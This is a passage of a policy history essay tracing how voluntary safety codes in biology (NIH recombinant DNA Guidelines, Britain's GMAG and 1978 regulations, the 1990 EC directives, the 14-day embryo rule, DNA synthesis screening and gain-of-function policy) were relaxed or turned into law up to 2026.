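NIH then revised the Guidelines about every three months. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K12, the host used in about 80 per cent of studies. Many investigators now had to notify only their local committee. The revision also created a voluntary scheme for companies to register experiments and have NIH check their committees. In November 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for other hosts and further reduced the notification requirements. In July 1981 it exempted most work with K12 and a few other hosts from the Guidelines.

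Baltimore and another biologist, Allen Campbell, wanted to go further and turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code. Their proposal, which the advisory committee discussed in April 1981, would have kept the prohibitions but lowered containment for most other experiments and removed every penalty. NIH did use those penalties against Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who tried in 1980 to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation. After an investigation, NIH restricted his grants.

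A working group under Susan Gottesman, a biologist, rejected the voluntary code, but the full committee still drafted one that replaced even the prohibitions with warnings. Gottesman then proposed simpler rules that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required advance review of some experiments. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for her version, and NIH published it in April. That June the committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it.

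| Clause in 1976 | What NIH did with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels of physical containment | Kept the scale, now BL1 to BL4, but assigned most work to lower levels | Weakened |
| Weakened hosts, certified by NIH | Exempted most K12 work from the Guidelines | Weakened |
| Ban on DNA from highly dangerous microbes | Allowed the work with review and suitable containment | Weakened |
| Ban on cloning very potent toxins | Allowed it with NIH's approval | Weakened |
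| Ban on spreading drug resistance | Allowed it with the NIH director's approval | Weakened |
| Ban on making plant diseases worse | Dropped the ban and relied on containment | Vanished as a ban |
| Ban on release into the environment | Allowed it with approval, then left most cases to other agencies | Weakened |
| Ban on harmful cultures over 10 litres | Approved large-scale production, then set containment standards for it | Weakened |
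| Local committee | Added outside members | Strengthened |
| Open committee minutes, recommended only | Required institutions to post them online from 2025 | Strengthened |
| Accident reports | Kept them | Survived |
| Loss of funding | Kept it and extended it to an institution's privately funded work | Strengthened |

NIH relaxed almost every limit on what scientists could do, but it kept or strengthened the clauses on who oversees them and the penalties for violations.

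### Evidence or influence

Fredrickson and Berg thought the risk had proved smaller than scientists first feared. Fredrickson wrote that the original authors should have consulted more experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely K12 was to cause an epidemic. By 1981 Berg no longer considered his early concerns warranted and supported the Baltimore-Campbell proposal. Good evidence supported this view. Tests on human volunteers suggested that K12 did not establish itself outside the laboratory. By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot knew of no demonstrated hazard.

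Susan Wright, a historian of genetic engineering policy, argues that much uncertainty remained and that the evidence did not require any particular policy. She argues that leading researchers and the new biotechnology industry shaped the outcome, helped by a political mood that favoured deregulation. Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy who sat on the Cambridge review board, was also a prominent critic of leaving such decisions to scientists. The board's report said that "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not make them alone.

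The record partly supports Wright. The Falmouth finding concerned only epidemics and a single strain. It did not rule out illness in a laboratory worker, and it provided little evidence about the other hosts for which NIH later relaxed the rules. NIH proposed its programme for assessing the risks in April 1979, four months after it issued the first relaxed version of the Guidelines. Baltimore, who led the campaign for a voluntary code, ran a laboratory that the rules constrained.

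Other facts do not fit her account well. The advisory committee began its revision in January 1977, when few companies used the technique, so commercial pressure does not explain why it began. The Cambridge board had no research of its own to protect and still agreed that the work could proceed. If the regulated scientists had controlled the outcome, the committee would probably have abolished the penalties in 1982, but it voted heavily against doing so. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, points out in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that several industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. They may have been responding to the same evidence, but they may also have feared falling behind.

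Evidence of low risk is a better explanation than influence for why NIH relaxed the Guidelines. Influence better explains why companies still faced weaker requirements than universities doing the same experiment, because low risk was a reason to relax the requirements for every laboratory.

### Old statutes for new products

Federal agencies partly filled that gap with laws written for other purposes. When NIH relaxed the Guidelines in December 1978, HEW's secretary, Joseph Califano, asked regulators to use their existing powers over private research. Regulating private work became more urgent once companies had organisms to sell or release. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria that University of California scientists had altered to protect crops from frost. A federal court stopped the test the next year because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects.

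In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided regulation among agencies without a new statute. It held that regulators should judge a product by its characteristics and use, whatever technique had produced it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated food and medicines under its existing law. The Department of Agriculture regulated genetically altered crops under plant-pest statutes. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated microbes used as pesticides under pesticide law. It covered many other industrial microbes under the Toxic Substances Control Act by treating a new microbe as a new chemical.

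The frost bacteria were released in a Californian field in 1987 under a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency. By then a permit system had replaced the ban on release, much as Fredrickson had expected once agriculture had a use for such organisms. Companies now needed permission, enforced by statutory penalties, which the 1976 clause had never required of them. But the framework dealt mainly with products and releases, and it did not make the NIH Guidelines binding on private laboratory research.

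### The Guidelines in 2025 and 2026

The advisory committee took on the review of gene therapy, but NIH gradually handed that over too. In 1995 NIH agreed to decide jointly with the FDA which proposals needed the committee's review, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. A year later it proposed to abolish the committee, but kept it after scientists and others objected. In 2016 NIH limited the committee's reviews to exceptional cases, and in 2019 it ended them and gave the committee a new name and a broader advisory role.

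The Guidelines are still a condition of funding, so a private laboratory without that funding has to follow them only if a local ordinance or a contract requires it. In 2025 NIH began what it calls a modernisation initiative to review its biosafety policy. One issue is whether oversight should depend more on an experiment's risk than on whether it uses recombinant DNA. That change could extend oversight to hazardous work the Guidelines have never covered and exempt more of the routine work they still cover.

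Cambridge's ordinance would keep the last version of the Guidelines in force as city law if NIH gave them up altogether. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that 130 companies hold permits in the city.

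## How Britain and the European Community put genetic engineering rules into law, 1975–1990

From August 1978, anyone in Britain planning a recombinant DNA experiment had to notify the authorities first, whether they worked for a university or a drug company. By then the US Congress had spent more than a year on bills that would have covered American companies, but it passed none of them. British scientists had received the same warnings from Berg's committee as American scientists, and the first official working party on the subject had advised against legislation.

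Britain had also had a recent laboratory accident. In March 1973 a technician fell ill with smallpox after watching an experiment at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Her doctors suspected meningitis and put her on a public ward, where two people visiting another patient caught smallpox and died. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, thinks the outbreak partly explains why Britain reacted so quickly to the Berg letter, since a government working party was already studying dangerous microbes. In July 1974 the Medical Research Council, a public funder, sent its laboratory directors confidential letters that effectively banned the experiments Berg's committee had questioned.

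### The Ashby and Williams reports

Within a week of the letter's publication in Nature, the research councils' advisory board had set up a working party under Lord Ashby, the head of a Cambridge college. Its report came out in January 1975, a month before the Asilomar Conference. The working party wanted the research to continue under rigorous safeguards, with a code of practice, a central advisory service and a safety officer in each laboratory. It thought a statutory system would be "unreasonably difficult" to introduce, according to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament.

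Russell criticises the group for listing hazards and benefits without explaining how it weighed them. The group mentioned germ warfare but set it aside as outside its remit. The science writer Bernard Dixon objected, under the headline "Not Good Enough", that the group wanted no pause while scientists developed the safeguards. Few others argued about it in public. In *Tailored genes*, Dixon (1975) called the press and television coverage "remarkably restrained".

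In August 1975 the education secretary, Fred Mulley, appointed a second working party to write the code. Chaired by Sir Robert Williams, director of the Public Health Laboratory Service, it consulted trade unions and employers as well as scientists. The Williams report of August 1976 set out four categories of physical containment. Even the lowest was stricter than NIH's P2, and the highest was equivalent to P4. But the code had no counterpart to NIH's EK scale for weakened organisms, and it did not ban any experiment outright.

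It also assigned very few experiments to a category. An American who wanted to clone monkey DNA could look up the required containment in the NIH Guidelines. A British biologist had to describe the experiment to a central advisory group, which would choose a category after considering the DNA, the laboratory's facilities and the staff's training. Williams and his colleagues expected the group to build up "case law" and to adjust its advice as knowledge improved.

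They disagreed with Ashby on legislation. They wanted the scheme to start at once on a voluntary basis, but they also recommended regulations requiring laboratories to notify the advisory group before starting work. Mulley accepted the report's general principles (Hansard, 1976).

### Trade unionists and the public on the advisory group

The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) first met in December 1976. It had 19 members: a chairman, eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists, four representatives of the public interest and two of management. At that time NIH's advisory committee had only one member who was not a scientist. The Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs, a union with members in laboratories, had lobbied Williams's working party for a central committee with union seats. Shirley Williams, who had succeeded Mulley as education secretary,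 feared that appointing too many scientists from such a small field would in effect let them regulate themselves.

Her department chose the public representatives without publishing its criteria. After two years it asked one of them, the philosopher of science J. R. Ravetz, to stand down. He had been active and sometimes critical, and he wanted to stay. The official reason was to keep "balance and continuity", but Russell is unconvinced because two of the other three public representatives were keen to leave.

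Companies were wary of GMAG for a different reason, fearing that proposals they sent it would reach their rivals or invalidate later patents. The union members refused any secrecy agreement that might compromise their duty to their members. In December 1977 GMAG began a six-month trial of a compromise. If the chairman agreed that a proposal was commercially sensitive, only members who had signed a confidentiality declaration and had no conflict of interest could see it. Three of the four union members had signed by March 1978, according to Hansard's *Genetic manipulation* (1978). Shirley Williams told a parliamentary committee that the compromise was "probably the furthest any country has gone" in regulating private research of this kind. The committee still complained in its report that GMAG now seemed to have "first and second class members".

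The advisory group for dangerous pathogens, made up entirely of experts, had a worse record. In 1978 a photographer at Birmingham University caught smallpox and died. Two years earlier, one of the group's inspectors had visited the university's smallpox laboratory and overlooked the lack of an airlock and a shower, because he trusted the reputation of the virologist who ran it. His deference to a colleague is close to the danger Shirley Williams saw in a small field regulating itself, although a trade unionist might not have noticed the missing airlock either. The government later added union representatives to that group too.

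### How ministers made notification compulsory

Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974, before anyone was considering legislation on recombinant DNA. Officials later used it for genetic engineering, as Taylor explains in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*. The Act requires every employer and self-employed person to protect workers and the public as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means weighing the cost and trouble of a precaution against the risk. It created the Health and Safety Commission to set policy and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to inspect workplaces and prosecute offenders. It also allows ministers to add detailed regulations, which take effect unless Parliament votes to annul them. A minister told MPs in November 1976 that such regulations would not normally be debated (Hansard, 1976).

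The commission published its first draft of the regulations on the same day as the Williams report, and scientists attacked the draft. It covered any work intended or likely to change an organism's genes. Read literally, this included making yoghurt, spraying roses with pesticide and having children. Scientists also feared that a legal bureaucracy would weaken GMAG. The commission consulted GMAG on a narrower definition, and the final regulations took effect on 1 August 1978.

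In the meantime, laboratories notified GMAG voluntarily. By mid-February 1978 it had received 102 proposals from 27 centres, some of them industrial. Only four proposals needed the highest level of containment.

The 1978 regulations required anyone planning genetic manipulation, the official British term for the technique, to notify both HSE and GMAG. Ministers extended the legal definition of "work" so that the duty also covered people without an employer, such as research students. Failure to notify was a criminal offence under the 1974 Act, and a higher court could impose an unlimited fine.

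Sources disagree about whether a laboratory also had to follow GMAG's advice. Shirley Williams told Parliament that HSE would make sure laboratories had "sought and followed" it, according to Hansard's *Genetic engineering and manipulation* (1978). Russell points out that no regulation required them to follow it. According to Taylor, who worked for HSE, inspectors in practice used GMAG's guidance as the standard for judging whether a laboratory had met its general duty under the Act. A biologist who ignored GMAG therefore broke no specific rule but risked prosecution for carelessness. The scientists' code gained force much as an industry standard can in a negligence case, except that an inspector could act before anyone was harmed.

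A laboratory could not start work in either of the top two categories until HSE had inspected it, and HSE could visit any laboratory unannounced. But HSE had only three specialist inspectors for genetic manipulation in January 1979 and no regular programme of return visits. Officials also doubted how well prosecution would work, after it had proved difficult to prosecute Birmingham University over the smallpox death.

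The Williams report is good evidence that codes are steps towards law, because it contained a code and also called for legislation. The new duty was easy to meet, since laboratories were already notifying GMAG of their work. Having to admit an inspector they had not chosen was harder, and that requirement came from the 1974 Act, which Parliament had written for workplaces in general.

### Relaxation under the statute

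Britain relaxed its rules even though they had legal force. In November 1978 GMAG published a new method of choosing containment, based where possible on numerical estimates of the risk in each experiment, and later adopted it. By July 1980 it was reviewing its guidelines again. Hansard (1980) records a minister telling Parliament that the experiments would remain subject to the 1974 Act whatever GMAG changed.

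In 1984 ministers abolished GMAG, citing a growing expert consensus that the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared", according to Hansard's *Genetic manipulation advisory group*. A committee under the Health and Safety Commission took over. Taylor lists its members as employers, trade unionists and experts, and doesn't mention representatives of the public, who had sat on GMAG. The drug industry's association and the chemical company ICI had asked for much the same arrangement several years earlier, so in Britain, as in the United States, the evidence and the industry's wishes favoured the same outcome.

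British regulators could relax the rules easily because the 1978 regulations fixed only the duty to notify. The containment categories stayed in guidance, which the advisory group could rewrite without going back to ministers. The general duty also became lighter as estimates of the risk fell, because it requires employers to take only precautions proportionate to the risk. Fredrickson had defended guidelines over a statute because NIH could revise them faster, but Britain had both a statutory duty and revisable guidance.

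The 1978 regulations became outdated because their definition of genetic manipulation covered only DNA inserted with a vector, and they did not apply to the later use of an altered organism. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) did not replace them until November 1989, when *The Genetic Manipulation Regulations 1989* came into force. The new regulations covered the use and release of altered organisms as well as their construction. Each laboratory now had a legal duty to assess risks and set up a local safety committee, both of which had previously been guidance. Anyone planning to release an altered organism had to give HSE 90 days' notice. Laboratories doing low-risk work no longer had to report each experiment beforehand. After an initial notification, they could list such work in an annual return.

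NIH had made a similar exchange by 1982. Unlike the US rules, the British rules continued to bind every company, whether or not it took public money.

### The European directives of 1990

In 1976 the European Science Foundation, an association of research bodies, recommended the Williams report as a model for Europe, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts. Governments were free to ignore the recommendation, and some European countries still had no rules in the late 1980s, according to Eubios' *Shaping Genes*.

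On 23 April 1990 the European Community's member states adopted two directives, laws that each state must put into effect through its own legislation. Directive 90/219/EEC covered the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work in laboratories and factories. Member states had until 23 October 1991 to comply, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 1990/219* (1990). Britain's *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 1992* (1992) came into force in February 1993, more than a year late.

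Directive 90/220/EEC covered the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms. Scientists needed consent from their national authority to run a field trial. A company that wanted to sell a modified organism also applied to one national authority, which circulated the application to the other member states. If any objected and the authorities could not agree, the European Commission put the case to an international committee. An approved product could be sold in all twelve member states.

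| Asilomar statement, 1975 | British rules, 1976–1989 | European directives, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Match containment to estimated risk | Four categories; risk assessment a legal duty from 1989 | Legal duty to assess risk; stricter containment for riskier organisms |
| Use weakened organisms | Taken into account case by case | Lighter rules for organisms with safe hosts |
| Defer the most dangerous experiments | No bans | No list of banned experiments |
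| Defer harmful cultures over 10 litres | Allowed with suitable containment | 10 litres is an example of the limit for small-scale work |
| Investigator judges the risk | Advisory group advises; HSE inspects | User judges; national authority checks |
| No clause on release | Voluntary review, then compulsory notice | Consent required |
| No clause on misuse | None | None |

The central Asilomar idea, that containment should match the estimated risk, thus became law across the Community. The Asilomar participants had also wanted weakened host organisms as an extra barrier. In 1986 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, proposed that factories could use ordinary industrial precautions if their organisms could hardly survive outside the fermenter. The contained-use directive drew heavily on that work, and under it a weakened host also qualified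 a company for lighter regulation.

Britain dropped the category of deferred experiments. The Medical Research Council's 1974 ban was temporary, and the Williams code that followed contained no bans, whereas NIH spent several years replacing its bans with permits.

The release of genetically engineered organisms into the environment was the most heavily regulated activity in 1990, although the Asilomar statement had not addressed it. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), which covered release, begins from the principle "that preventive action should be taken". Regulators did not first have to show that an organism was dangerous. In 1977, by contrast, American officials had been unable to rely on their workplace safety law because there was no "recognized" hazard.

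The directives also kept the 1970s assumption that using the technique is itself a reason to regulate. The White House had rejected that assumption for products in 1986. Taylor reports unease about the directives' approach because it implied that a genetically modified organism carried different risks from the same organism produced by conventional breeding. Industry groups feared that the release directive would be a disguised moratorium. For laboratory work, however, British law has continued to become less strict. Under the rules described in HSE's *GMOs and the law*, experiments in the lowest of four risk classes do not have to be notified individually, while those in the top two need consent.

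### Why Britain legislated and the United States did not

The 1974 Act is the most direct explanation, because it let ministers regulate without a new bill. British scientists attacked the Health and Safety Commission's draft much as American scientists attacked Kennedy's plan for an independent commission. The British scientists delayed the regulations and narrowed the definition, but they had no bill to defeat. West Germany had guidelines by 1978, and its research minister then sought a new statute. The Max Planck Society and other research organisations had defeated it by 1980, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*.

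The government's power to make regulations under the Act does not explain why it used that power, and Ashby's working party had overlooked the Act entirely. Union pressure may be part of the reason, since the unions wanted to prevent accidents and not just sue after them, but it explains the membership of GMAG better than it explains the law. The lobbying Russell describes was for a central committee and seats on it, and West Germany's advisory commission had union members too. The Conservatives, who took office in 1979, also kept the regulations and extended them ten years later.

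Russell also emphasises that Britain was smaller and more centralised. It had no states with their own rules, so the argument over preemption that divided Congress never arose. In West Germany, the federal constitution complicated the drafting of the law. But the United States and West Germany both had federal governments and needed new legislation, so comparing them with Britain cannot show which obstacle mattered more.

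## Three later codes in biology: embryo research, DNA synthesis and dangerous viruses, 1979–2026

Recombinant DNA may be a poor guide to how codes usually fare. Its hazards looked smaller as scientists learned more, which made it easy for NIH and GMAG to relax the limits. Three later codes in biology give some idea of whether it was typical. They concern how long scientists may grow a human embryo in the laboratory, which DNA sequences companies may sell and to whom, and whether virologists may make viruses more dangerous.

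### The 14-day rule

After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in England in July 1978, HEW asked its Ethics Advisory Board whether the American government should pay for IVF research. The board, which included doctors, lawyers and ethicists, reported in May 1979 that such research was acceptable on certain conditions. One was that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. By then an embryo in the body has normally finished implanting in the womb.

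HEW never acted on the report, and in 1980 it let the board lapse. HEW's rules required the board to review any IVF project before funding it, so without a board no IVF project could receive federal money. Congress removed that requirement in 1993, but since 1996 it has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. The federal government has never limited how long privately funded scientists can grow embryos, whether to 14 days or any other length.

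The same 14-day limit became law in Britain. A committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in July 1984, for a different reason. At about 15 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the axis of the body will form. Until roughly then the embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. The committee admitted that development is continuous and that no single stage matters more than the rest, but it wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety. Three of its 16 members opposed all research on embryos.

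Warnock's committee asked for a statutory licensing authority and criminal penalties. In February 1985 the House of Commons went much further, voting 238 to 66 in favour of Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research. Supporters of the research stopped the bill only by using up the time for debate. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority. Its scientific, medical and lay members wrote guidelines that included the 14-day limit, visited clinics and approved research projects, but they could not punish anyone. In 1989 the Authority changed "Voluntary" in its name to "Interim" to stress that it was waiting for a law.

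The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act followed in 1990. It bars any licence from allowing an embryo to be kept or used once the primitive streak has appeared, which the law takes to have happened by the end of 14 days, not counting time in a freezer. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. A public body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), took over the licensing in 1991.

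The 14-day limit survived partly because Parliament was debating whether to allow embryo research at all. Ministers had drafted two alternative clauses, one allowing research under licence and one banning it, and MPs had a free vote. Lowering the limit to ten days would not have won over those who objected to any research, and supporters of research did not need it raised to 20. Warnock later defended using a number of days, arguing that anyone can count to 14, whereas biologists can dispute when an embryo has reached a given stage.

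The limit also did not restrict scientists' work at first. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, points out that nobody could grow a human embryo for 14 days when Parliament set the limit. It began to restrict research in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

Pressure to change the rule has grown since, including from the HFEA. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended a new maximum of 30 days, which would let researchers study early organ formation and the closing of the neural tube, the structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. The council expects benefits such as fewer miscarriages and more successful IVF. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable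 condition of the licence. The council had also held a public dialogue with Sciencewise, a government-backed programme, in which participants wanted any new limit to be clear and set in law (*14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research*, 2025). Parliament would have to amend the Act, since the HFEA has no power to waive the limit.

### Screening DNA orders

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups responded in the following years with screening software that gene synthesis companies could choose to use. In 2009 five of these companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and published a common protocol.

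Under the protocol, a company compares the sequence a customer orders with a database of genes from dangerous pathogens. If the order matches, an expert checks what the sequence does and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The company also checks the customer's identity and keeps its records for at least eight years. The consortium had no outside inspector, and a supplier that did not want the expense did not have to join.

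The American government took up the idea in 2010, but as advice. The central clause then went through four official versions:

| Text | Smallest order to screen | Who checks the supplier? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' protocol, 2009 | Any gene | Nobody outside the company | Nothing formal |
| Federal guidance, 2010 | 200 base pairs | Nobody | Nothing |
| Federal guidance, 2023 | 200 nucleotides, later 50 | Nobody | Nothing |
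| Federal framework, 2024 | 200 nucleotides, later 50 | Supplier vouches for itself | Customer risks its federal funding |
| National policy, 2026 | 50 nucleotides | A federal standards agency tests the screening | Loss of funding, a ban of up to five years, possible fraud case |

The 2010 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extended the advice to single-stranded DNA and RNA, and to buyers, in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*.

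The 2024 framework turned the advice into a funding condition. According to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the preparedness office of HHS, recipients of federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gave researchers a start date of 26 April 2025 for this purchasing requirement. Nine days after that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

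They took 18 months, and the new policy came out on 5 November 2026. NTI, a charity that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's main duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers that want federally funded customers must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years, the same period as in the companies' 2009 protocol. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

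CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains researchers, explains the largest change from 2024, which is that the government will no longer rely mainly on suppliers' own assurances. NIST will verify the screeners and send test orders to see whether dangerous sequences get through, and HHS will publish a list of suppliers that meet the standard. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts whether NIST will have the money for it, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a news report in China Science Daily.

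Other biologists quoted there see larger gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that an attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, so the many already in laboratories can still make anything. She adds that people can alter DNA without ordering it.

#### What binds suppliers in late 2026

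The November policy takes effect in stages and will not fully apply to grantees until October 2027. For now, an American company that sells DNA without screening the order generally breaks no federal law. The select agent regulations are a narrow exception, controlling anyone who holds genetic material that can directly produce a listed virus. Even after October 2027, a supplier with only private customers will be free to skip screening.

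Britain's government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, which would make screening compulsory in the European Union if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to have some effect abroad sooner than any treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply.

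Two bills in Congress would cover private customers too. The Senate's S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, is sponsored by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require screening by every supplier with American customers, backed by audits and adversarial tests, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an article from the conservative think tank AEI. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). A third, narrower bill would have NIST write technical standards. All three will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already asking for a merged bill in the next Congress.

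The companies that would have to obey this law want it. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the other signatories. The AI executives would bear little of the cost. The manufacturers have a plainer motive, because a law would make their competitors pay for safeguards too. The preamble to the November policy acknowledges that responsible firms compete with firms that save money by skipping them.

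That is good evidence for the view that codes are steps towards law, since the people who wrote the code are asking for a statute based on it. But the code has existed since 2009, and Congress has not yet passed such a statute. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that govern them.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the journals planning to publish the work to leave out the details. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They wanted time to explain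 the benefits and discuss the risks.

The pause lasted a year. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they asked colleagues to wait if their government had not yet decided on conditions for the work, including anyone with American funding. The pause resembled the one Berg's committee requested in 1974 and had a similar purpose, but the researchers did not write a safety code to replace it.

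The government did that instead, and kept changing its policy. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other pathogens in federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals by the respiratory route. It asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. In 2017 it replaced the pause with guidance that let departments fund such work after a special review. The guidance covered any pathogen that, once enhanced by scientists, was likely to be highly virulent and to spread uncontrollably among people. NIH had similarly replaced most of its bans on recombinant DNA work with permits.

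A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research", called for a replacement policy, and ordered new rules for DNA screening.

#### The policy of July 2026

The replacement arrived 14 months later. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

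1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. helping it to defeat an immune response or a vaccine;
3. making it resist useful treatments or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

These seven are almost word for word the ones in a policy the federal government published in March 2012, during the flu researchers' pause. Most of them go back to a list of worrying experiments that a National Academies committee of scientists drew up in 2003, and the third resembles the drug-resistance clause in the Berg letter. But the 2012 policy required only a review of a listed experiment, and only if it used one of 15 named pathogens and toxins. In 2026 nearly the same words, now somewhat less precise,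 define a ban that applies to every pathogen.

A laboratory might grow tuberculosis bacteria with a new antibiotic to see how they become resistant. The 2012 policy did not cover this experiment because tuberculosis was not among the 15 agents. Under the 2026 policy, the experiment plainly produces the third outcome. Whether the government may pay for it depends on whether it "could result" in serious harm to health, farming, the economy or some other important system, and a footnote adds that possible medical benefits should be weighed against the harm. To apply the ban, somebody therefore has to judge the harms and benefits before the experiment has produced any results.

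This case is realistic, since about half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that they are still suspended. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gronvall sees it as meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. By contrast, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the official summary, says the policy will replace several subjective standards with "a single, clear standard".

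A list of 15 agents is easy to apply, but there is a case for dropping it because it goes out of date and misses a harmless virus that someone has made dangerous. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) presents the new approach as a shift from particular pathogens to the possible consequences of the work. NIH wants to make a similar change to its own Guidelines, and a draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace them with a policy on all biohazards. Without a list, however, researchers can no longer simply look up whether the policy covers their work.

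Enforcement is stronger than under any earlier policy. Investigators must declare in writing whether their work might fall under the ban. A committee at their institution assesses doubtful cases before they go to a single national review body, which may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a banned result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future funding. Because grantees must accept that compliance affects whether the government pays them, a false declaration may also count as fraud.

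The policy calls the review body independent, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set it up, and it only makes recommendations to them. Chargaff's objection to NIH's double role therefore still partly applies.

The ban still does not cover privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must check their privately funded projects for research of the banned kind and report it every year. Other institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. According to a footnote, stopping the research everywhere in the United States would take a statute.

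The timetable is also inconsistent. One passage gives agencies 180 days to issue their detailed guidance, and another gives them 120. The 120-day deadline would fall in mid-November 2026, which is when Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) says the policy takes effect. The May 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

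### Wording, licensing and cost

| | Human embryos: British Act, 1990 | DNA orders: US policy, November 2026 | Dangerous pathogens: US policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Anyone who keeps or uses an embryo | Federal grantees and their suppliers | Federal grantees and their institutions |
| When? | By the primitive streak or day 14, whichever is first | Before the supplier fills an order | Before applying for money, and throughout the project |
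| What must they do? | Stop | Screen the order and verify the customer | Avoid seven outcomes; submit doubtful cases |
| Who checks? | HFEA | NIST and HHS | Institution, then a national review body |
| What follows a breach? | Up to ten years in prison | Loss of funding; possible fraud case | Loss of funding; possible fraud case |

Limits survived better the more exactly scientists or officials could state them. Parliament could copy the 14-day limit without arguing over what it meant. The 50-nucleotide threshold is just as exact, but it determines only which orders a supplier must screen. Someone still has to decide which sequences are dangerous, and NIST will have to keep the list of them up to date. The pathogen rule has no numerical limit, and three administrations have rewritten it since 2014.

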